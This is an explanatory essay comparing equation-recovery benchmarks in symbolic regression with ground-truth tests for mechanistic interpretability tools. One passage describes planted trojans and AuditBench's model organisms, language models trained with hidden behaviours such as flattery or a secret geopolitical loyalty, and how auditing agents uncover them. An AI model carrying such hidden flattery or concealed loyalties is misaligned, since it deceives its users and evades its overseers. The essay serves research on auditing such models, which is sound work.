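# What equation-recovery benchmarks teach about testing mechanistic interpretability tools

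## What it means to recover a mechanism

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of data, including both the form of the formula and its constants. Scientists use it to look for laws in measurements. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In both fields, a method can return an answer that accounts very well for the evidence but is wrong. To find out how often this happens, a tester needs problems with a ground truth, meaning a true answer that the tester knows and the method does not. Such problems are easy to create in symbolic regression, since anyone can write down an equation and generate data from it. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by building a chosen computation into a network and checking whether a tool finds it.

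### Fitting a formula and finding it

Ordinary regression adjusts the constants in a fixed form, such as a straight line. A symbolic regression program builds its own candidate formulas from variables, constants and elementary operations such as +, ×, log and sin. It typically stores each candidate as an expression tree, with each operation above its inputs. The tree for (x + y) × z, for example, has × at the top, + and z below it, and x and y below the +.

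Many programs search for a formula by altering such trees. In genetic programming, a prominent family of methods, the program keeps a population of trees, selects the ones that fit the data best, swaps branches between them and repeats. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average error on the data plus λ times the formula's complexity, where a larger λ allows more error in exchange for a simpler formula. A common measure of fit is R², the share of variation in the target that a formula's predictions account for, which is 1 for a perfect fit.

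A good fit can come from the wrong formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues mention x² and x² + log x, which are indistinguishable in slightly noisy data when x is large. Suppose the true formula is x² + log x (natural logarithm), and someone measures it at evenly spaced points between x = 50 and x = 100, with random errors of typical size 10. These errors are small compared with the measured quantity, which runs from about 2,500 to 10,000.

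| x | x² + log x (true) | x² | x² + 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 2,503.9 | 2,500.0 | 2,504.3 |
| 75 | 5,629.3 | 5,625.0 | 5,629.3 |
| 100 | 10,004.6 | 10,000.0 | 10,004.3 |

On these measurements, x² has an R² of about 0.999975 and the true formula about 0.999979. A program that may add a constant will improve on x² with x² + 4.3, which stays within 0.4 of the true value over the whole range. Reliably distinguishing x² + 4.3 from the true formula would take tens of thousands of measurements. It is also simpler than the true formula, so the penalty on complexity favors the wrong formula. The mistake becomes obvious only outside the range. At x = 0.1, the true value is −2.3, while x² + 4.3 gives 4.3.

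Kahlmeyer and colleagues also give an example of a cruder failure, which appears in extrapolation. They fit a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of an object cooling by Newton's law, under which its temperature falls exponentially towards that of the room. The polynomial is accurate for those 35 minutes, but beyond them it predicts that the object will become colder than its surroundings.

Recovery is a stricter standard than fit. A method recovers a formula if it returns the true one or an equivalent, such as x(x + 1) for x² + x. The recovery rate is the share of test problems on which it succeeds. Testers usually run the equivalence check with a computer algebra system, such as SymPy, which manipulates formulas symbolically. SRBench, a public benchmark for symbolic regression, made comparisons of this kind routine. Such a benchmark is saturated when the leading methods all score so high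 that their scores no longer separate them.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that a method that reliably finds known laws is the most credible one for finding unknown laws. How well this inference holds depends on how closely the test problems resemble the real ones. The same is true when interpretability tools are tested on networks whose internal mechanisms are already known.

### Circuits, ablation and sparse autoencoders

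A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the previous layer. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input. Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Their main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and small subnetworks called MLPs, which transform the information at each position separately.

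A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the induction circuit, which continues the sequence A B C A B with C. One attention head marks each position with the token just before it, and a later head uses the mark to find the C that followed the first B. Circuit discovery is an automated search for such a subset. Testers compare the results with a reference circuit, which is either a planted circuit or one that researchers have already published.

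The main way to test a circuit is ablation, which means replacing a component's signal and observing what changes. For example, if zeroing the output of the first head in the induction circuit stops the network from predicting C, then the prediction depended on that head. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a component's signal with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on another prompt, which the paper calls resampling.

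*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes taking activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them into a run on "the capital of France is". The components that push the answer from Paris towards Rome are the ones that matter to the difference between the prompts. The experiment gives no information about what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

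Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. If the full network gives C a probability of 0.90, a circuit that gives it 0.88 on its own is highly faithful on that prompt, while one that gives it 0.30 is not. Usage of the term varies, and Barez and colleagues report that researchers often also require that removing the circuit damages the behaviour. They also say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

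A high average score can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the network's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that hand-built circuits, and those from most of the automated methods it tested, preserve most of a network's correct answers but account poorly for its errors. If a circuit answers correctly where the network errs, it has not captured how the network works, even if it performs the task well.

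Some tools look for smaller units than heads and MLPs, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For example, it might represent the activations at the word "blue" as a strong colour feature plus a weak adjective feature, with thousands of other features at zero. It approximates the activation vector h by Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary and most entries of z are zero. The standard training objective, as Barez and colleagues give it, is ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z. Symbolic regression also penalises both error and complexity, and the same risk applies here, because a compact description can reconstruct the activations without consisting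 of the features that the network uses.

### Why testers plant the answer

Nobody knows the right explanation of an ordinary trained network, because training rewards correct outputs however the network arrives at them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A tester who had written down the expected method beforehand would have marked down a tool for reporting the true one.

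Interpretability tools and their users almost certainly make mistakes. Sharkey and colleagues discuss a case in which people assigned very different meanings to the same directions in the activations of BERT, an early language model, depending on which dataset the examples came from. This is a reason for suspicion, but it does not give an error rate, because nobody could tell which interpretation was right. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem. Validating a procedure for checking circuits requires testing whether it separates true circuits from false ones, but the true circuits are unknown for the networks of interest.

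Planting a mechanism removes this obstacle. The experimenter chooses a computation or a set of features, builds it into a network or dataset, and keeps a description of it as the ground truth, as Gupta and colleagues did for the 86 small transformers in their benchmark. If a tool then omits a component of the planted circuit or includes one from outside it, the tester can count the error.

Planting a behaviour is much easier, but it gives much less to test a tool against. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) planted trojans, in which a trigger in the input causes an unexpected output. More recent work uses "model organisms", language models that researchers train to show a chosen behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 of them, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI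 agent investigates a model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them names the behaviour.

In such a test, the ground truth is a description of what the model does. The experimenters themselves do not know which components produce that behaviour, or how. In *AuditBench*, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Its best result, 58.0%, came with a tool that generates varied texts for the model to continue and does not access the model's activations. An investigator can therefore pass the test without learning anything about the mechanism. This is acceptable if the aim is to catch bad behaviour, but a pass is not evidence that the investigator has recovered the mechanism.

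A behaviour may not reliably narrow down its internal cause. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods for each. They tuned the training so that versions of a quirk showed it about equally often. How well interpretability tools could read the quirk from the activations still varied widely with the training method.

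Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published models by another method while keeping each one's hidden decision rule. They then applied the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words. Its success in recovering the rules improved most on the models whose general abilities had improved most. Because only the behaviour was planted, we can't tell whether the differences in both studies lie in the mechanism itself or merely in how clear a trace the training left.

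### How the two fields line up

The comparison between the fields rests on four pairs.

| Symbolic regression | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Formula | Circuit |
| Fit to the data | Faithfulness |
| Equivalent formulas | Equivalent mechanisms |
| Measurement noise | Variation in prompts or random seeds |

A symbolic regression program receives only inputs and outputs; *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes its task as inferring a formula for an unknown function "which can only be queried". An interpretability tool, by contrast, can read and replace any activation in the network. This is a great advantage, but the task is also more demanding, because recovering a mechanism means finding how the network computes its function, and two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

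Suppose two tiny networks both compute 2x + 2. The first doubles x and then adds 2, while the second adds 1 and then doubles. The formulas 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are equivalent, so an equivalence check rightly accepts either. But the mechanisms differ: for x = 3, the intermediate number is 6 in the first network and 4 in the second. Ablating this number by replacing it with zero reveals the difference, because the first network then returns 2 and the second returns 0. If each network instead receives its own intermediate number from a run on x = 5, both return 12 and the difference is hidden. Whether two mechanisms count as equivalent therefore depends partly on which interventions the tester allows, whereas the equivalence of two formulas does not.

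For the same reason, a formula that reproduces a network's outputs does not yet explain the network. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) points out that nothing guarantees that a formula found by symbolic regression captures the features the network learned. Symbolic regression can still be combined with mechanistic interpretability. The method in *Opening the AI black box* (2024) fits formulas separately to the component functions inside a recurrent network (one that processes its input step by step), then assembles the formulas into a Python program.

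Another similarity is that fit and faithfulness often guide the search as well as grade its result. Genetic programming keeps the trees with the lowest error, and many circuit-discovery methods keep the connections whose ablation changes the output most. A flaw in the score can therefore misdirect the search, and improving the search will not fix the flaw. Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two circuits of equal size sometimes gets the higher faithfulness score.

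The last pair is the loosest. Measurement noise enters through the data, and a tester who generates the data can set its amount, whereas variation in interpretability results has several sources, including the wording of the prompts and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Barez and colleagues call resistance to such changes stability. One of their measures is the average similarity between pairs of results from runs with different seeds. Agreement across seeds is limited evidence that a result is correct, because a tool may return the same wrong circuit every time.

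Disagreement between circuits is also ambiguous. When two connections are nearly tied, a program that prunes connections one by one may end up with a different circuit depending on which it drops first. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that if nobody has checked how seeds and ties affect the result, a reported circuit may be unstable or may be one of several equally plausible solutions. Instability is a fault in the tool, but if several solutions are equally plausible, a tester who accepts only one reference circuit will mark sound answers as errors.

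## SRBench and exact recovery of equations under noise

SRBench scores fit and recovery separately on the same problems. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues introduced it in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021) because researchers were still testing new methods on a few easy formulas, often with basic genetic programming as the strongest baseline. The scores from that study are now out of date, but later papers still use its problems and its definition of recovery.

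### The 2021 comparison

The study tested 14 symbolic regression methods on 252 datasets. For 122 of them, no formula was known, so La Cava and colleagues scored only accuracy and simplicity, and included seven ordinary machine-learning methods for comparison. The other 130 had known formulas.

Of these, 116 are equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, taken from a set of 120 published by the physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark. SRBench left out one equation whose data were missing and three with arcsin or arccos, which most of the programs could not handle. The remaining 14 problems come from Steven Strogatz's textbook *Nonlinear Dynamics and Chaos*. They describe seven systems, each with two quantities that change over time, and each problem is to find the formula for one quantity's rate of change. For two interacting species with populations x and y, for example,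 the growth rate of the first is 3x − 2xy − x².

Each method had ten trials per problem at each noise level. A trial used a random three quarters of the data for training (at most 10,000 rows) and the rest for testing. The search stopped after a million evaluations or eight hours.

The noise consisted of random errors in the target y. Their standard deviation was γ√((1/N) Σ yᵢ²), which is the noise level γ times the typical size of the target values, and γ was 0, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Because the errors scale with how large the values are and not with how much they vary, the same γ can be mild on one problem and severe on another. For a target with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, a γ of 0.1 gives errors of typical size 1, as large as the variation the program is supposed to explain.

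### What counted as a solution

La Cava and colleagues call a returned formula a symbolic solution if it is not a constant and differs from the true formula only by either an added constant or a nonzero constant factor. SymPy simplifies the expressions first, and when it fails to simplify them fully, a correct answer can count as wrong.

Suppose the true formula is f.

| Answer | f − answer | f ÷ answer | Verdict |
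|---|---|---|---|
| f + 5 | −5 | f/(f + 5) | passes |
| 2f | −f | 1/2 | passes |
| 2f + 5 | −f − 5 | f/(2f + 5) | fails |

The third answer combines two errors that the definition allows only separately. So 2f is a solution when f is true, and 2f + 5 is a solution when 2f is true, but 2f + 5 is not a solution when f is true. Unlike equivalent formulas, symbolic solutions therefore do not form groups of interchangeable formulas.

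Under this tolerance, an equation can pass with the wrong scale, sign or zero point. If the true equation for kinetic energy is ½mv², then mv², −½mv² and ½mv² + 5 all pass, even though the last assigns energy to a body at rest. In a force law, the wrong sign can turn attraction into repulsion.

Such gross errors should be rare, because they fit the data badly and the programs minimise error. The tolerance mostly helps formulas with a slightly wrong leading constant. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-trained Symbolic Regression* (Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the force on a charge in an electric field, F = qE. E2E, a neural network pre-trained to write formulas from data points, returned 0.998qE from one sample and 1.02qE + 0.014q − 0.039E from another. Both are close to the truth near the data, but only the first passes.

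### How noise lowers recovery

Without noise, AI Feynman, Udrescu and Tegmark's own program, found exact solutions most often, 53% of the time on average. The next method, GP-GOMEA, found them 27% of the time. It uses a form of genetic programming that learns which parts of a formula to keep together. At the highest noise level, four other methods did better than AI Feynman. Three of them (gplearn, AFP and AFP_FE) use genetic programming, and the fourth, DSR, trains a neural network to propose formulas and rewards it for those that fit.

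Other methods did not have to do well to overtake AI Feynman. The table compares AI Feynman's published recovery rates with the share of problems on which its formulas fitted with an R² above 0.999. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan, 2026) reports the recovery rates, and *MorphingNet* (2026) provides the R² figures.

| Noise level | R² above 0.999 (all 130 problems) | Exact recovery (116 Feynman problems) |
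|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 55.8% |
| 0.001 | 73% | 33.1% |
| 0.01 | 69% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.7% |

As the noise level rose from zero to 0.01, AI Feynman's share of good fits hardly changed, but its recovery rate fell by about three quarters. A tester who looked only at the middle column would conclude that AI Feynman tolerates moderate noise well. This R² compares predictions with the target values before noise was added. Measured against the noisy values, even the true formula would have an R² of at most about 0.99 at a noise level of 0.1.

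Recovery falls partly because noise makes constants inexact. Suppose a program has found the right form of the equation and only needs to fit one overall factor by least squares. The typical relative error in that factor is γ/√N, where γ is the noise level and N is the number of training rows. With 10,000 rows and a noise level of 0.1, the error is 0.001, so a factor of 2 might come out as 1.998 or 2.002.

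The definition allows an error in the overall factor, but most formulas have other constants. In 3x − 2xy − x², each of the three coefficients has its own error, and the definition allows only an error that scales all three by the same factor. A program that returns 3.002x − 1.999xy − 1.001x² therefore scores nothing, even though this is the right law for any practical purpose.

*Func-JEPA* (Moreno Arcas, 2026) shows how much exact recovery depends on the way a program handles constants. Seven programs received the same 64 values of each of 50 functions. With 1% noise, the six existing programs recovered none of the formulas exactly, and the median relative error of their results ranged from 0.5% to 32%. Moreno Arcas attributes these failures to the programs fitting their constants to the noise. The seventh program, Moreno Arcas's own, writes constants as simple fractions and recovered 62%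 of the formulas. Assuming simple constants helps greatly when the true constants are simple, as they were here because the test functions came from the same families as the program's training data. On 100 less familiar formulas without noise, Moreno Arcas's program recovered 10%, while the widely used PySR recovered 17%.

The way AI Feynman searches is probably a second cause of its losses. If polynomial fitting and brute force fail, it trains a neural network on the data and uses the network to look for ways to split the problem. For example, if the formula is y = μ√(a² + b² + c²), a program that detects that μ only multiplies the rest can search for the two factors separately, which is far easier than searching for the whole formula.

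The program needs an accurate network to detect such a split. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, use the same strategy and describe the test for a sum. If f is a function of u plus a function of v, then the second derivative ∂²f/∂u∂v is zero everywhere. They found that standard networks are generally too inaccurate for such tests, so a program misses real splits and finds false ones. After a false split, the search can no longer reach the right form. Noise in the data makes the network even less accurate.

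Noise can also make a wrong formula fit the data as well as the right one, whatever the search method. Li, Marinescu and Musslick (2023) built pairs of formulas to test this in *GFN-SR*. One pair is x² − 4x + 3 and 4(1 − √x), for x between 0 and 1. From about x = 0.12 upwards, the two never differ by more than 0.09. At x = 0.4, for example, their values are 1.56 and 1.47. Li and colleagues gave the programs 20 training points with 10% noise, which typically shifts the first formula's values by about 0.087. The formulas clearly separate only below x = 0.12, reaching 3 and 4 at x = 0, and on average only two or three of the 20 points fall in that range.

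DSR recovered 4(1 − √x) in 18 of 20 trials when it was the true formula, but recovered x² − 4x + 3 in only one of 20. The high rate on the first formula is therefore weak evidence that DSR can tell the two apart, since it may tend to return the square-root formula when both fit. Li and colleagues' method, which samples many good candidates instead of concentrating on one, recovered the two formulas in 85% and 95% of trials, respectively. The data therefore contained enough information to separate them, at least for a search that considered both.

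When even that information is missing, the complexity penalty usually determines which formula is chosen, though a more complicated wrong formula can also score best by fitting some of the noise.

### Accurate formulas that are not the true ones

Operon's strengths and weaknesses were the opposite of AI Feynman's. Operon combines genetic programming with a least-squares fit of the constants in each candidate. On the 122 problems without a known formula, where AI Feynman did poorly, Operon's predictions were significantly more accurate than those of every other method in the study, including popular machine-learning methods such as XGBoost. On the 130 problems with a known formula, Operon rarely found it, although many of its answers had nearly perfect scores on the test data.

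La Cava and colleagues also ranked the methods by the share of answers with an R² above 0.999, which they call a weaker notion of a solution. This ranking was much closer to the one for problems without a known formula. MRGP, a genetic programming method that fits a weighted sum of the pieces of a formula, came first on the Feynman problems by this measure but third from last of the 14 methods by symbolic solutions. Several other methods that build formulas as such sums also did badly at recovery, since most true formulas do not have that shape.

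An R² of 0.999 allows a typical error of about 3% of the target's standard deviation (the square root of 0.001). Even a much stricter threshold can be met without recovering the equation. *MOSAIC-SR* (Zheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) required a normalised squared error below one millionth, which corresponds to an R² above 0.999999. On the Nguyen problems, a set of 12 short formulas, PySR met this standard on 91.7% but recovered only 8.3%.

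Zheng and colleagues also ran SBP-GP, another genetic programming method, on a revised version of the Feynman problems with physically realistic ranges for the variables. On the 30 easiest problems, it fitted 87.3% with an R² above 0.999 but recovered the equations for 8.0%.

A variant of these problems adds one to three input columns unrelated to the target. This cut DSR's recovery rate on the easy problems from 46.7% to 10.0%, while its share of good fits rose from 63.3% to 76.7%. A scientist who used the resulting formulas to decide which quantities matter could be badly misled, even if R² was high.

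Some of the gap, however, comes from how strict the test is. In Moreno Arcas's comparison, Operon recovered 6% of the noiseless formulas exactly, but 96% of its answers were within a small distance of the true function. They also stayed extremely accurate when extrapolating, which formulas of the wrong form rarely do. Many of them were probably the true function with imprecise constants or unnecessary terms.

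Operon's recovery rate also depends on the test. Voigt and colleagues measured 23% on SRBench formulas with fresh data, and Zheng and colleagues measured 7.1% on the Strogatz problems. *EditSR* (2026) places Operon among the best at recovering noiseless Feynman formulas, but its recovery rate falls more steeply than other methods' as noise increases. The poor 2021 result therefore applies to one version of the program with one set of settings. The gap between fit and recovery is better established because it appears in many methods and several benchmarks.

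### One formula for many laws

Voigt and colleagues directly tested whether a good fit could come from flexibility alone. There was reason to suspect this of E2E. It had the best fits of the four purely pre-trained models they tested but recovered almost none of the true formulas, and its answers averaged about 20 operations, compared with seven or eight for PySR.

For each of two, three and four variables, they picked one Feynman problem at random and used E2E to generate a formula for it. They then kept the formula's skeleton, which is its structure with every constant left open, and refitted the constants to the data of every other Feynman problem with the same number of variables. Because the skeleton was generated for a different law, any success had to come from the constants.

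The table gives the average R², with the number of free constants in brackets. The polynomials are for comparison.

| Refitted to each problem | 2 variables (14 problems) | 3 variables (33 problems) | 4 variables (27 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E skeleton | 0.989 (12) | 0.736 (18) | 0.679 (12) |
| Linear function | 0.855 (3) | 0.679 (4) | 0.656 (5) |
| Quadratic | 0.981 (6) | 0.882 (10) | 0.891 (15) |
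| Cubic | 0.996 (10) | 0.929 (20) | 0.949 (35) |

Among laws with two variables, a single skeleton fitted the others almost perfectly on average. With four variables, one skeleton still scored 0.999 on a formula for the average energy of a quantum oscillator and 0.958 on the unrelated formula for a centre of mass. Voigt and colleagues conclude that E2E is a flexible curve fitter, and that its accuracy is not evidence that it has found a law's structure.

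They also call the skeleton a universal approximator, which is too strong a claim. With four variables, it barely beat a linear function on average, and most of its ten best fits fell short of 0.999. A quadratic did much better than the skeleton with three or four variables. The quadratic's success still supports the main point, because nobody would take a quadratic that fits 27 physical laws fairly well for the mechanism behind any of them.

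The experiment is a useful control for any method that fits adjustable explanations. In interpretability, a tester could fit an explanation written for one network to another network known to compute something else, with the same freedom to adjust it. If the score stays high, the explanation's score on the first network is weak evidence that it describes that network's mechanism.

### Recovery rates in 2026

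On noiseless data, the best programs now score far higher than the 2021 results. Ibata and colleagues report that their program, NestyNet-SR, recovers all 120 of the original Feynman equations exactly. It had only 2,000 training and 2,000 validation points per equation, but it also received the physical units of every variable. Units rule out many candidates, since a formula cannot add a length to a time or take the logarithm of a mass. Experimenters usually know their units, so providing them is realistic, but it makes the result harder to compare with those of programs given only numbers.

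Irwin and colleagues used SRBench's own protocol and scoring code to test a program that looks for a differential equation that the data satisfy and then solves it. The program recovered 74.1% of the Feynman problems and all 14 Strogatz problems, compared with previous best published rates of 55.8% and 29.5%. Its formulas matched the test data to nine decimal places on 90.8% of the Feynman problems, and Irwin and colleagues attribute the gap between 74.1% and 90.8% to correct answers that the symbolic check did not recognise. Without noise, then, both sets are close to saturation for the strongest programs, but ordinary programs still miss many of the equations. On the Strogatz problems, Zheng and colleagues measured recovery rates of 64.3% for their own method and 42.9% for PySR.

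Under noise, the picture depends heavily on what counts as recovery.

| Program | No noise | Noise level 0.1 | Standard under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman (2021) | 55.8% | 0.7% | SRBench definition |
| Vitrify Exact Learning (2026) | 74.1% | 0.0% | SRBench definition |
| NestyNet-SR (2026) | 100% | close to half | right form, any constants |

The program of Irwin and colleagues recovers almost no equations once noise is added. Even at a noise level of 0.001, it recovers 0.9%, compared with 33.1% for AI Feynman. They built it for numbers known to many digits, and they recommend ordinary symbolic regression for measured data.

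Ibata and colleagues use a looser standard under noise. They take the formula that their program, NestyNet-SR, found in noisy data, refit its constants to noiseless data, and count a success if the fit is then perfect to within 10⁻¹⁰. The refit corrects errors that noise caused in the constants, so a formula fails only if its form is wrong. By this standard, NestyNet-SR recovers close to half of the equations at a noise level of 0.1. The program can therefore find the right form despite a good deal of noise, which a test that required exact constants would not show.

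Some recent papers avoid the problem by scoring only fit. *MorphingNet* reaches an R² above 0.999 on 96–97% of the 130 problems at the three lower noise levels, compared with 85–88% for the best methods in SRBench's published results. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) uses the same threshold for a chart labelled "ground-truth recovery". On the Strogatz problems, its best model meets the threshold in 99.3% of runs without noise and 65.0% with 10% noise, while Operon drops from 86.4% to 5.0%. These gains in accuracy are real, but the 2021 results and the E2E experiment both show why accuracy scores cannot replace recovery rates.

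The noiseless results also call for some caution. These equations have been public for years, and Irwin and colleagues say they had the published test suites in view while developing their program. After they froze its code, 132 new problems were generated from less familiar functions. The program recovered 50 of these from ordinary tables of data, and the best competitor recovered 23.

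## How the check for equivalent formulas changes the score

A program's recovery rate depends on the formulas it returns and on how the tester checks whether they are correct. The effect of the check is easiest to see when testers use different checks on the same problems. Several groups have scored programs on the Feynman equations, each using its own check.

### The revised Feynman problems

*Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the data for all 120 equations and called the result SRSD. In the original data, most variables are random numbers between 1 and 5, whatever they stand for, and even the speed of light varies. Friction (F = μN) and the force on a charge (F = qE) are therefore the same problem, because each is a product of two numbers from the same range. About a quarter of the original problems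 have at least one such duplicate.

In SRSD, physical constants have their real values. For the electric field of a charge, E = q/(4πεr²), a program no longer receives a column of values for ε. It has to use the data to find a constant based on the true value, 8.854 × 10⁻¹². The variables cover ranges typical of an experiment, usually two orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale. For example, the stiffness of a spring runs from 100 to 10,000. Narrow ranges can hide the difference between two laws, such as the Lorentz transformation of relativity and the older Galilean one.

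The benchmark has 30 easy problems, 40 medium ones and 50 hard ones. A second version of each set adds the irrelevant input columns that cut DSR's recovery rate. On the easy problems in this version, 47.8% of DSR's answers with an R² above 0.999 used at least one irrelevant column, while none of PySR's did.

Matsubara and colleagues also wanted to give partial credit, so they added a score based on edit distance. An edit inserts, deletes or renames one node of an expression tree. The score is the number of edits needed to turn the answer's tree into the true one, divided by the number of nodes in the true tree and capped at 1. Lower scores are better. SymPy simplifies the formulas first, and every number becomes the same symbol, so the values of constants don't affect the score.

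They asked 23 volunteers, who had doctorates or were studying for one, to rate answers to 24 problems on a scale from 1 (completely different from the true equation) to 5 (equivalent). The ratings had a correlation of −0.42 with edit distance and 0.005 with R². The comparison may be somewhat unfair to R², because many of the answers were included for having the best R² for their problem, which probably left little variation in R² to correlate with the ratings.

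Edit distance can also give a nearly correct formula and a wrong one the same score. The tree for qE has three nodes. If the multiplication in a product of several factors counts as one node, the answer 0.998qE needs one edit, to delete the constant, and q + E also needs one, to rename the operation. Both have a distance of 0.33 (one edit divided by three nodes), although the first is accurate to 0.2% and the second adds a charge to a field. *SymbolicArena* (2026) gives an equivalent answer a score of 1, and any other answer half the cube root of (tree similarity × overlap in variables × overlap in operators). With the same edit distance, q + E scores 0 because it shares no operator with qE, while 0.998qE scores about 0.44 if the evaluator does not accept it as equivalent.

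### How SymPy compares two formulas

For the recovery rate itself, Matsubara and colleagues kept SRBench's check, in which SymPy tries to reduce the difference or the ratio of the two formulas to a constant. Suppose the true formula is v₁/(2(1 + v₂)) and a program returns 0.5v₁/(v₂ + 1). Their ratio is

[v₁/(2(1 + v₂))] × [(v₂ + 1)/(0.5v₁)].

Here v₁ cancels, then 1 + v₂ cancels, and 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1 is left. No variable remains, so the answer passes.

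SymPy simplifies by applying rewriting rules, such as expanding products and cancelling common factors. If a variable remains, either the formulas differ or SymPy missed the steps that would have removed it. Kahlmeyer and colleagues try several strategies in turn, including expansion and trigonometric identities, and count an answer as wrong if none succeeds within a time limit. They therefore call the recovery rate a lower bound.

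No future version of SymPy can remove this uncertainty completely. Testing whether f and g are equal means testing whether f − g is zero everywhere, and Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no general procedure can always decide this for formulas that combine rational numbers, π, the logarithm of 2 and a variable x using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine, exponentials and absolute values.

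The proof uses sin(πx), which is zero exactly when x is a whole number. Formulas containing it can therefore encode equations whose unknowns must be whole numbers, including some with unknowns in the exponents. No general procedure can decide whether these equations have solutions, and Richardson used this to show that no procedure can decide, for every such formula A, whether A is ever negative. The formula |A| − A is zero everywhere exactly when A is never negative, so a procedure that could always recognise zero could also decide whether A is ever negative.

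The theorem does not rule out reliable checks for simpler families of formulas. For example, a program can always decide whether two ratios of polynomials with exact fractions as coefficients are equal by multiplying everything out. Most benchmark formulas are short, so the errors that matter in practice usually have more ordinary causes.

A check based on algebra can also accept a wrong answer. Matsubara and colleagues note that SRBench's code ignores terms with coefficients below 0.0001. This is a reasonable way to remove small terms left by rounding when every quantity lies between 1 and 5, but it is risky with real physical constants. One SRSD problem, on radio waves in a hollow metal tube, has the formula π√(1.1274 × 10⁻¹⁸v₁² − 1/v₂²), where v₁ is the wave's angular frequency and v₂ is the width of the tube. If applied unchanged, the rule would discard the first term under the root,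 even though that term is about 113 and the second is 100 when v₁ = 10¹⁰ and v₂ = 0.1.

### Equal formulas that SymPy missed

PySR's results on SRSD show how much can depend on the check. On the hard problems, 38% of its answers had an R² above 0.999, but only 4% counted as recovered. The other 34% could be wrong formulas that fit well, or correct ones that SymPy did not recognise.

*Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (Martinek, 2025) includes a table of equivalent SRSD formulas for which SRBench's check fails. The constants in the table have five significant digits.

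| Problem | One form | Equivalent form |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler effect | −v₁/(3.3356 × 10⁻⁹v₂ − 1) | −2.9979 × 10⁸v₁/(v₂ − 2.9979 × 10⁸) |
| Driven oscillation | v₁v₂/(v₃(v₄² − v₅²)) | v₁v₂/(v₃(v₄ − v₅)(v₄ + v₅)) |
| Normal distribution | 0.39894 exp(−v₁²/2) | 0.39894/√exp(v₁²) |
| Normal distribution | 0.39894 exp(−v₁²/2) | 0.39894 × 0.60653^(v₁²) |

In the Doppler formula, 2.9979 × 10⁸ is the speed of light, c, in metres per second, and 3.3356 × 10⁻⁹ is its reciprocal. Their product should be 1, but with the rounded values it is about 0.99998, so v₂ does not cancel in the ratio of the two forms, (v₂ − c)/(0.99998v₂ − c). More digits bring the product closer to 1, but a computer algebra system that works with decimals may still treat 0.9999999999 and 1 as different numbers. The last pair has the same problem. Because 0.60653 is a rounded value of e^(−1/2), the two formulas as written are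 not exactly equal, and even a perfect algebra program would not count them as equivalent.

SymPy's command for expanding products turns (v₄ − v₅)(v₄ + v₅) into v₄² − v₅², so whether a pair like this passes depends on which commands the tester runs and in what order. The square root of an exponential is a subtler case because SymPy allows variables to be complex by default, and √exp(z) and exp(z/2) can have opposite signs when z is complex. SymPy therefore should not treat the two forms as equal unless the tester declares v₁ to be real.

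### From 26.7% to 44.7%

Martinek's alternative, FastSRB, is a list of acceptable forms for each problem. About every 15 seconds during a search, the code checks the best formulas so far. If one has a relative error below 0.000001% on the test data, the code simplifies it with SymPy, rounds its constants to five significant digits, and ends the search if the result matches an entry on the list.

The code saves promising formulas that match nothing on the list of accepted forms, and a person inspects them afterwards. A new form is added to the list if it is algebraically equal to the original and has at most 20% more operators and operands than the reference formula. It then counts retroactively, and later tests can recognise it automatically. The matching is very literal, so the list for one formula about the energy of an oscillator has separate entries for v₂² + v₃² and v₂² + 1 × v₃².

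Martinek tested SymbolicRegression.jl, the search engine that PySR uses, and compared the results with those Matsubara and colleagues had published for PySR.

| SRSD problems | PySR with SRBench's check | Search engine with FastSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| Medium | 30.0% | 46.0% |
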